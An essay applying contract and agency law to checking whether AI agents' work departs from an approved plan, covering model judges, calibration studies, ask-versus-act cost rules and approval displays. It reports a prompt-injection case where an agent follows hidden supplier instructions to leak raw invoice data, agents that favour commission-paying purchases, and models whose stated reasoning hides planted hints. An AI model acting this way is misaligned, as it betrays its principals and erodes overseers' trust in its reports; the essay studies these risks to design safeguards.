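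The choice of model also matters. Rizner argues in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* that choosing a model is itself a legal judgment, and cites a study he co-wrote on how models differ on breach and remedies. He works for a company that sells legal software, but the point doesn't depend on trusting its products. If one model treats a breach as a wrong and another treats it as a cost to compensate, they may give different answers about library Y even with identical prompts.

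### Telling models how to interpret a rule

Judges interpret unclear laws using methods such as keeping closely to the text or reading it in light of its purpose. He et al. tested whether such methods make models agree more often. They adapted 56 rules from the principles Anthropic published for its Claude models, such as "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment". Five models then judged whether chatbot responses from real conversations complied with each rule.

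For 20 of the 56 rules, the models were not unanimous on more than half of the conversations, and for two of those rules, they were not unanimous on more than 85%. A single dissenting model was enough to prevent unanimity, so most of the models may still have agreed in many of these cases.

The researchers measured disagreement by entropy:

*D* = −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*)

Here *p*(*y*) is the share of judges that give verdict *y*. With two possible verdicts, *D* is 0 if all the judges agree and 1 if they split evenly. A four-to-one split gives 0.72.

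They then took the five rules that caused the most disagreement and told the models to interpret them using one of twelve methods. The models disagreed most, or nearly most, when they were given no method. No method worked best for every rule. Many reduced disagreement about a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for a rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

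Rewriting a rule had a larger effect. In a second experiment, He and colleagues used one model with twelve different methods as a panel of interpreters. They had another model reword five rules to reduce disagreement among the interpreters. One rule originally required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and other cruelty, and the new version required it to "not promote or condone" them. Average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027.

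The new wording is clearer partly because it requires less. Interpreters could disagree about whether a cake recipe meets the original rule, since it doesn't oppose torture, but it plainly meets the new one. Most of the seven people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change in meaning. He and colleagues nevertheless acknowledge that a rule that is applied more consistently may no longer match what its author intended.

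Rewording the clinic's standard would carry the same risk. If someone replaced "no material increase in cost" with "no increase of more than 10%", every competent judge would accept $43, which is 7.5% above $40, but they would all be wrong if $40 was the exact amount of a grant.

The models in these experiments were small by current standards, and the rules covered good behaviour in general, not the details of a plan. The experiments support telling a judge how to read a commitment, but they don't show which reading a particular client would want.

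### Confidence in wrong answers

An AI judge could pass doubtful cases to a person if its confidence scores showed when it was likely to be wrong. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested this with 60 disputes under Indian contract law. The study asked three AI services for a verdict, the legal authority for it, and a confidence score from 1 to 10.

| Service | Wrong verdicts out of 60 | Wrong verdicts with confidence of 9 or 10 |
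|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 7 | 4 |
| Perplexity | 14 | 9 |
| Meta AI | 19 | 19 |

Sending only low-confidence verdicts to a person would have caught three of ChatGPT's seven mistakes and none of Meta AI's. The services were least accurate, at 50% to 70%, on ten cases about a 2018 change in the law. John and colleagues suspect that the many older judgments in the training data outweighed the new statute, but they could not inspect the models to check. In one case, Perplexity invented a seven-day period for fixing a breach, when the law required 30 days' notice.

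The prompt probably made the overconfidence worse by instructing each service to act as a senior judge and give a definitive verdict. A prompt meant to let a model judge express uncertainty should at least offer "unclear" as an answer. Even then, a judge that has no information about the clinic's staff has no particular reason to answer "unclear" about library Y.

### Testing the legal tests

None of these experiments gave a model the section 241 factors or the "surprise or hardship" test and asked it to judge an agent's work. In a suitable experiment, real clients would approve plans and give private reasons for their commitments. Agents would do the work, and each client would then decide whether to accept each departure, refuse the work, or insist on being asked. The clients should decide before seeing any model's verdict. Their payment shouldn't depend on their answers, because some might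 then object to a trivial departure to escape a bad bargain, as the rubber company did in 1915.

Model judges would assess the same departures with five different prompts:

1. Does the work match the plan?
2. Is any departure material? (The prompt gives no definition.)
3. Would any departure cause this client surprise or hardship?
4. Is any departure material under the five factors in section 241?
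5. Would this client refuse the work or want to be asked first?

The last prompt shows whether the legal language adds anything to a plain question. The researchers should also write a version of that prompt that is as long and detailed as the section 241 prompt, since detailed instructions can help even when they aren't about law. Each judge would answer each question several times in different wordings, and lawyers and lay people would answer the questions too.

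Some cases should come in pairs that differ only in what the client needs. For example, two clients approve the same plan and receive the same website, built with library Y, but only one of them needs library X for its staff. A judge that sees only the plan and the website has the same evidence in both cases, so if it gives the same answer to both, it will be right about exactly one, whichever legal test it uses. The researchers could then add each client's reason to the prompt and measure how much the judge improves.

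The experiment wouldn't have to be very large. If a model answered correctly 80% of the time with one prompt and 90% with another, about 200 cases per prompt would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The researchers should report false alarms and missed departures separately, because a prompt could raise overall accuracy just by making the model approve more work.

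The results so far suggest that the client's reasons would matter more than the legal wording. Models did well at recovering ordinary contract terms and much worse at unusual ones, and a judge can't learn what is unusual about this client from a legal definition of "material". The wording could still help when the judge has the reasons but doesn't know how much weight to give them.

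## Combining the legal tests and the automated checks

Courts developed the doctrine of substantial performance largely to protect builders from losing the payment for months of work because they installed the wrong pipe. An AI agent that installs the wrong calendar library has no payment to lose, so much of the argument for leniency does not apply to it.

### What changes when the worker is software

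Courts judge a departure after it has happened. By the time Kent's case reached a judge, the pipe was inside the walls, and the court could only decide who should bear the loss. An agent can raise the question before it acts, when a change may take almost no work. But unlike a court, which hears from both sides, the agent has to predict what the person would say.

A court can also award damages, and the prospect of paying them gives people a reason to keep their promises. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) explains why this works poorly with AI agents. The law doesn't generally treat an agent as a person who can be liable for a breach, and a legal duty wouldn't by itself give the agent a reason to comply. The people and companies behind the agent may still be liable, but damages can't make a leaked patient record private again.

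These differences change how much each of the five factors in section 241 matters.

| Factor in section 241 | When an agent did the work |
|---|---|
| How much of the expected benefit the person loses | Matters as much as before |
| Whether compensation can make up for the loss | Matters less: the agent can't pay, though a seller might give a refund |
| How much the party at fault would forfeit | Mostly disappears, except for people the agent hired or bought from |
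| How likely that party is to cure the failure | Matters more: an agent can often redo work in minutes, but it can't unsend an email |
| Whether that party acted in good faith | Hard to assess, so disclosure is a better test |

Good faith is hard to assess because an agent's account of its own reasons is unreliable. Hoffman's *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents* distinguishes a record of what an agent was authorized to do and did from a trustworthy account of why. Software can already produce the record, but the account may not exist. Hoffman cites a 2025 Anthropic study in which planted hints changed a model's answers, but the model's stated reasoning mentioned the hints only about a quarter of the time. The clinic can find out whether the agent reported the switch to library Y, but it should give little weight to the agent's explanation for the switch.

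Forfeiture matters again when a company sells an agent's work for a fee. In an example from Ciliberto and colleagues, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. A neutral system holds the €300 fee until both are done. If the consulate refuses the visa, the family gets the €300 back, even if the agent has booked every night. The agency has a real payment to lose, so contract law applies directly rather than by analogy.

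### The person as a principal

The contract tests also assume two parties who each look after their own interests. A person who instructs an AI agent is more like a principal, the legal term for someone who has another person act for them. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an agent agrees to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. *Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015) describes the agent as an extension of the principal. The principal can give new instructions at any time, and the agent must interpret them as it reasonably believes the principal would now wish, a duty that a steel supplier does not owe its customers.

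Agency law is stricter than contract law about instructions. An agent must obey every lawful instruction and stay within its authority, and the Restatement's rule makes no exception for immaterial departures. If Kent had sent an employee to buy Reading pipe, the employee would not have been allowed to buy another brand, even if it was just as good.

Agency law gives an agent some room to fill gaps in its instructions. Under the Restatement, as quoted in Open Casebook, an agent may also do what is "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. Someone who asks a mechanic to repair a car's brakes doesn't have to approve the choice of wrench, but the request doesn't authorize a laboratory to develop new brakes.

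In an example from *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026), a manager tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. The assistant probably had implied authority to do so, because the manager stressed urgency and set no price limit. A similar example in *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) includes a $100 limit. A human agent who spent $150 without authority would then owe the principal the extra $50.

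In the clinic website example, the agent's implied authority easily covers the green button. Library Y is a harder case because the plan named library X. But the agent wrote that plan, and the clinic may have approved it without noticing the library's name. A reasonable agent could treat a detail it proposed as less firm than one the clinic asked for. A record of who proposed what would therefore help a checker judge how firm each commitment is.

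Agents also owe their principals loyalty, which a comparison with the plan can't test. Desai and Riedl imagine an agent that may spend up to $450 on a phonograph. It finds the same model for $300 and $350 and buys the more expensive one because its provider earns a commission. The purchase meets every commitment, yet a human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. Similarly, the clinic would have more reason to object to the tracker if it sent data to the company that supplies the agent.

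Applying agency law to AI agents is still an analogy. Kleinberger (2011), who wrote a treatise on agency law, states that a machine or computer program cannot legally be an agent. An appeals court recently took a similar view of Perplexity's shopping assistant in a dispute with Amazon. According to Forkast, the court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", though the statutes concerned access to computers, not contracts. Desai and Riedl also note that software cannot consent to an agency relationship and does not fear penalties. They use agency law as a list of problems that software designers should prevent, and the rest of this section does the same.

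A draft bill in the US Senate would turn some of these duties into law for agents that act for people on large online platforms. According to the *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (Office of Senator Warner, 2026), an agent could not act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It would have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep records of its actions, and no contract could waive these duties. The ban on acting against directions resembles an exact check, and the "reasonable expectations" standard resembles the surprise test for added contract terms.

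### Contracts the agent makes with others

Suppose the agent has signed a one-year hosting contract at $43 a month. Even if the clinic can refuse the website, it may still owe the hosting company $516.

The main US law on this question is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), written by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (1999). It defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without a person reviewing what it does. The official comments describe such a program as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. The drafters had simple ordering systems in mind, but they foresaw programs that could learn and act autonomously, and they let courts adapt the definition.

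Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". The section also covers an electronic agent that deals with a human being. Hoffman, in *Agentic...Zombies?*, reports that 49 states have adopted UETA and calls this an attribution rule, meaning that the law treats whatever the agent did as done by its user. But the rule leaves the terms of the contract to other law, as Utah's version shows (Counsel Stack, *Utah Statutes*, 2000). Section 14 can therefore attribute the hosting contract to the clinic, but it doesn't determine whether $43 is a material departure from the clinic's plan.

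An agent can also commit its user to terms the user never saw. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a dispute over terms printed on packages of roofing shingles. The court held that the terms applied to homeowners because the roofers they hired had opened the packages. An AI agent that clicks "I agree" while setting up a tracker raises much the same problem.

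A user can become bound by an agent's unauthorized act by carrying on as normal. In a hypothetical case from Hoffman, a company's purchasing agent completes 12,000 transactions over a weekend, and a configuration error makes it accept a clause that shifts legal costs to the company. On Monday, staff accept the goods and pay the invoices. A principal who knowingly takes the benefit of an unauthorized act ratifies it, or adopts it after the fact, including terms the principal never read. The clinic should therefore learn about any departures before it starts using the website.

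Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, read section 10 of UETA as letting customers reverse a transaction if a shopping agent gave them no means to prevent or correct an error, such as an order for 100 mugs instead of one. They say the parties can't contract out of this right. But the section's wording covers an error that an individual makes when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, so a mistake by the customer's own agent may fall outside it. Stern and Greenwood also acknowledge that the practical effects are largely untested.

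### A combined procedure

The following procedure combines the legal tests and the automated checks. It isn't a legal rule, and there is more evidence for its parts than for the procedure as a whole.

1. At approval, the person marks as conditions the commitments that the artifact must meet exactly. The person also sets tolerances where they matter and gives a reason for any unusual choice.
2. Before the agent does anything irreversible, and again when it delivers the work, a check compares the plan and the artifact in both directions, so that it catches additions too.
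3. A program checks the conditions exactly. If one fails, the agent repairs the work or asks, however small the difference.
4. A model judge or a person weighs each remaining departure. Does it defeat the purpose? Would it surprise the person? Can anyone reverse it? How easily can the agent cure it?
5. The agent accepts the departure, accepts it with disclosure, repairs it, or asks again.

The first step has to be quick, or people will mark everything or nothing. One way is to show them the plan and ask, "Which of these would make you refuse the work?"

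An agent can simply accept a choice that the plan left open, such as the colour of a button. It should disclose a small departure from something the plan specified, because a line in the final report takes little effort and gives the person a chance to object. It doesn't need new consent for a repair that restores the approved plan. It should ask the person when leaving the departure is risky and repairing it would take a lot of work or be impossible.

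*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) proposes a similar division for actions. Its example is an agent that rebooks business trips. The agent may rebook a domestic flight in the same cabin on its own if the fare rises by no more than $200. It asks about a fare close to the limit, and it must not buy an international ticket without approval. The framework is conceptual and the paper reports no experiments, but companies already delegate to employees in this way.

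### When to ask

An agent should ask when the probability of refusal times the loss exceeds the cost of asking:

*p* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the probability that the person would refuse the departure, *L* is the loss that asking would prevent, and *c* is the burden of asking. Purpose and surprise mainly affect *p*, while reversibility and ease of cure affect *L*. The burden of asking includes the person's time, any delay to the work, and the attention that each needless question takes away from later ones.

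If asking costs $5 and the person has a 10% chance of refusing, the agent should ask when more than $50 is at stake. Armesto and Kolb argue that more severe actions should require more confidence, but they don't specify how much. Under the cost rule, an agent should act without asking only if the probability that the person would accept is at least 1 − *c*/*L*. With *c* at $5, that minimum is 50% for a loss of $10, 95% for $100 and 99.9% for $5,000.

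Desai and Riedl distinguish between clarifying an instruction at the start and confirming an action just before it happens. They warn that an agent that confirms everything will frustrate its users. When the agent can foresee a problem, clarifying at the start usually wastes less work, because the agent hasn't yet built anything that an answer could spoil. But circumstances can change later. Under the American Law Institute's rules, an agent's authority ends when the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree. If the hosting company closed its European data centre after the clinic approved the plan, the agent should go back to the clinic before it moves the data.

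### The clinic's five departures

The numbers below are assumptions chosen to show how the procedure works. Asking the clinic costs $5. "Leave it" is the probability of refusal times the loss. "Ask first" is $5 plus the cost of the repair times the probability that the clinic will want it. For now, assume that the clinic marked no conditions and the website isn't yet in use.

| Departure | Probability of refusal | Loss if left in place | Leave it | Repair now | Ask first |
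|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four pages instead of five | 3% | $50 | **$1.50** | $10 | $5.30 |
| Library Y instead of X | 10% | $1,500 | $150 | $20 | **$7** |
| Hosting at $43 instead of $40 | 5% | $36 | **$1.80** | $15 | $5.75 |
| Patient data in the US | 80% | $20,000 | $16,000 | **$2** | $6.60 |
| Visitor tracker | 50% | $2,000 | $1,000 | **$1** | $5.50 |

The missing page makes almost no difference to the clinic, because the other four contain all the planned content. The agent should leave the pages as they are and mention the change in its report.

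The agent should ask about library Y, because it can't tell whether the clinic's staff need library X and the answer is easy to get. Replacing Y without asking would also be safe, but it would waste $20 in nine cases out of ten. The 10% chance of refusal is a guess, but asking is better than leaving Y in place as long as that chance is above about one in 300.

If the clinic marked $40 a month for hosting as a condition, a price of $43 fails the exact check, and the agent must find a cheaper host or ask the clinic. If it didn't, the agent accepts the price and discloses it, because the clinic probably won't mind an extra $36 a year. A recorded tolerance of up to $45 would also allow the $43 price.

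The procedure can still get the hosting wrong if $40 is the exact amount of a grant and nobody marked it as a condition. Somebody at the clinic might catch the mistake, but only if they read the disclosure.

The agent should move the database to the EU straight away, because moving it while it is empty takes almost no work and restores what the clinic approved. The table would be wrong if the database already held patient records, because moving them wouldn't undo the earlier transfer. In that case, the agent should stop and tell the clinic, which may need legal advice. If the clinic had marked EU storage as a condition, the agent would not need to estimate anything.

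The tracker would surprise many clinics, and the website works without it. The agent should remove it and report that it did so.

The clinic therefore gets one question, about the calendar library, and a short report on the other four departures.

### How often a flag is right

The probability of refusal in these examples was a guess. In practice, it will often come from an automated check, and most of the flags from a check that sounds accurate can be wrong. Suppose 10% of an agent's outputs depart materially from the plan, and a check detects 90% of those but wrongly flags 20% of the rest. For 1,000 outputs, the results would be as follows.

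| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material departure | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No material departure | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |

Only 90 of the 270 flags, or one in three, are correct. False alarms outnumber correct flags because there are nine times as many acceptable outputs as material departures.

Reducing false alarms would help much more than detecting more departures. Cutting the false alarm rate from 20% to 5% would raise the share of correct flags from 33% to about 67%, while perfect detection would raise it only to 36%. The share also falls as agents improve. If only 1% of outputs departed materially, about 4% of the original check's flags would be correct.

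A flag that is right one time in three can still help an agent decide when to ask the person. If asking costs $5 and 10% of outputs depart materially from the agreement, then without a check it is worth asking about any output with more than $50 at stake. That threshold falls to $15 for a flagged output. For an output that passes the check, the probability of a material departure is 10 in 730, so the threshold rises to $365.

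These calculations are a good reason to check conditions with a program and to show the results separately from the judge's flags. A failed condition is nearly always a real failure, provided the record and the measurement are correct. If the clinic sees that failure listed among the judge's doubtful flags, it may dismiss the whole list.

### Departures that add up

Small departures can each pass a check and still add up to something the person would refuse. Suppose the clinic accepts price increases of up to 5%, and the agent compares each new price with the previous one. After ten 5% increases, hosting that began at $40 costs about $65. The agent should compare every price with the one the clinic originally approved.

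A limit on the total also works better than a limit on each payment. In the travel example from Ciliberto and colleagues, the agency's agent may commit at most €2,000, including fees. It can divide the money between hotels in any way, but before each booking it must give a proof that the total will stay within the budget, and a program checks that proof.

The cost rule needs a similar correction. Suppose an agent makes 20 departures, each with an expected loss of 50 cents, and asking a question costs $5. No single departure justifies a question, but their combined expected loss is $10, so the agent should ask one question about all of them.

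Adding up the losses isn't enough when the departures interact. Armesto and Kolb point out that a company might let an employee draft a payment or approve one, but forbid the same employee to do both for one payment. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose user asks it to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent follows hidden instructions in a supplier's note and copies the raw invoice data into a report, then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a person who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

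The researchers tested what such a request should show. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the display showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
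| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The last display organized the same facts better than the log, but the difference in bad approvals between the two could be due to chance. Volunteers still approved 7 of 30 requests with each when the violation depended on a chain of several steps.

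The cost rule assumes that a person who is asked will give the right answer. With the shortest display, volunteers stopped only 45% of the bad requests, so asking them prevented less than half of the loss that the rule assumes. A better display can be worth the extra reading time. If a reviewer's time costs $1 a minute, the last display costs about 28 cents more per request than the first. It stopped another 31 of every 100 bad requests, so it pays for itself when *p* × *L* is above about 91 cents. This estimate ignores the good requests that people wrongly refused, which rose from 8% to 14%.

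Agency law has a comparable standard for consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal. Under the American Law Institute's rules, consent counts only if the agent disclosed the facts that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment, and if the consent concerns a specific act or a type of act the principal could expect. "May I use a different calendar library?" does not meet this standard. A better question would be, "The plan named library X. I used Y, which has the same functions, but your staff would need to learn it. Should I replace it?"

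### Requirements that need an expert

Asking a person to approve a departure doesn't help if they can't judge it. A clinic's manager may not know whether US storage is lawful or whether a booking form works with a blind patient's screen reader. The manager's approval would then be poor evidence that the departure is acceptable. When the clinic first approves the work, it should name someone else to decide such questions, much as a building contract names an architect.

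Ciliberto and colleagues build this into their contracts. When a requirement needs judgment, such as whether a hotel suits a family, the parties appoint an "expert" before the work starts, which can be a particular language model with a particular prompt. In their travel example, a model rates hotels from photos and reviews, and the agent may book only those rated at least 7 out of 10. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the model rates it 5. When the agent requests a new rating, the system returns the recorded 5, so the agent can't repeat the request until it gets a higher rating.

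A fixed expert makes the decision predictable and harder to manipulate, but not necessarily correct. The parties agree to treat the model's rating as true, even if the family would hate the hotel. That may be reasonable for a three-night stay, when a mistake would do modest harm and a human expert would cost more than the room.

The clinic should choose who checks the agent's work based on the possible loss. A model could check whether the website's text is easy to read, and a few patients could try the pages where its result is uncertain. Before the agent copies any records, a privacy lawyer should decide whether patient data may leave the EU.
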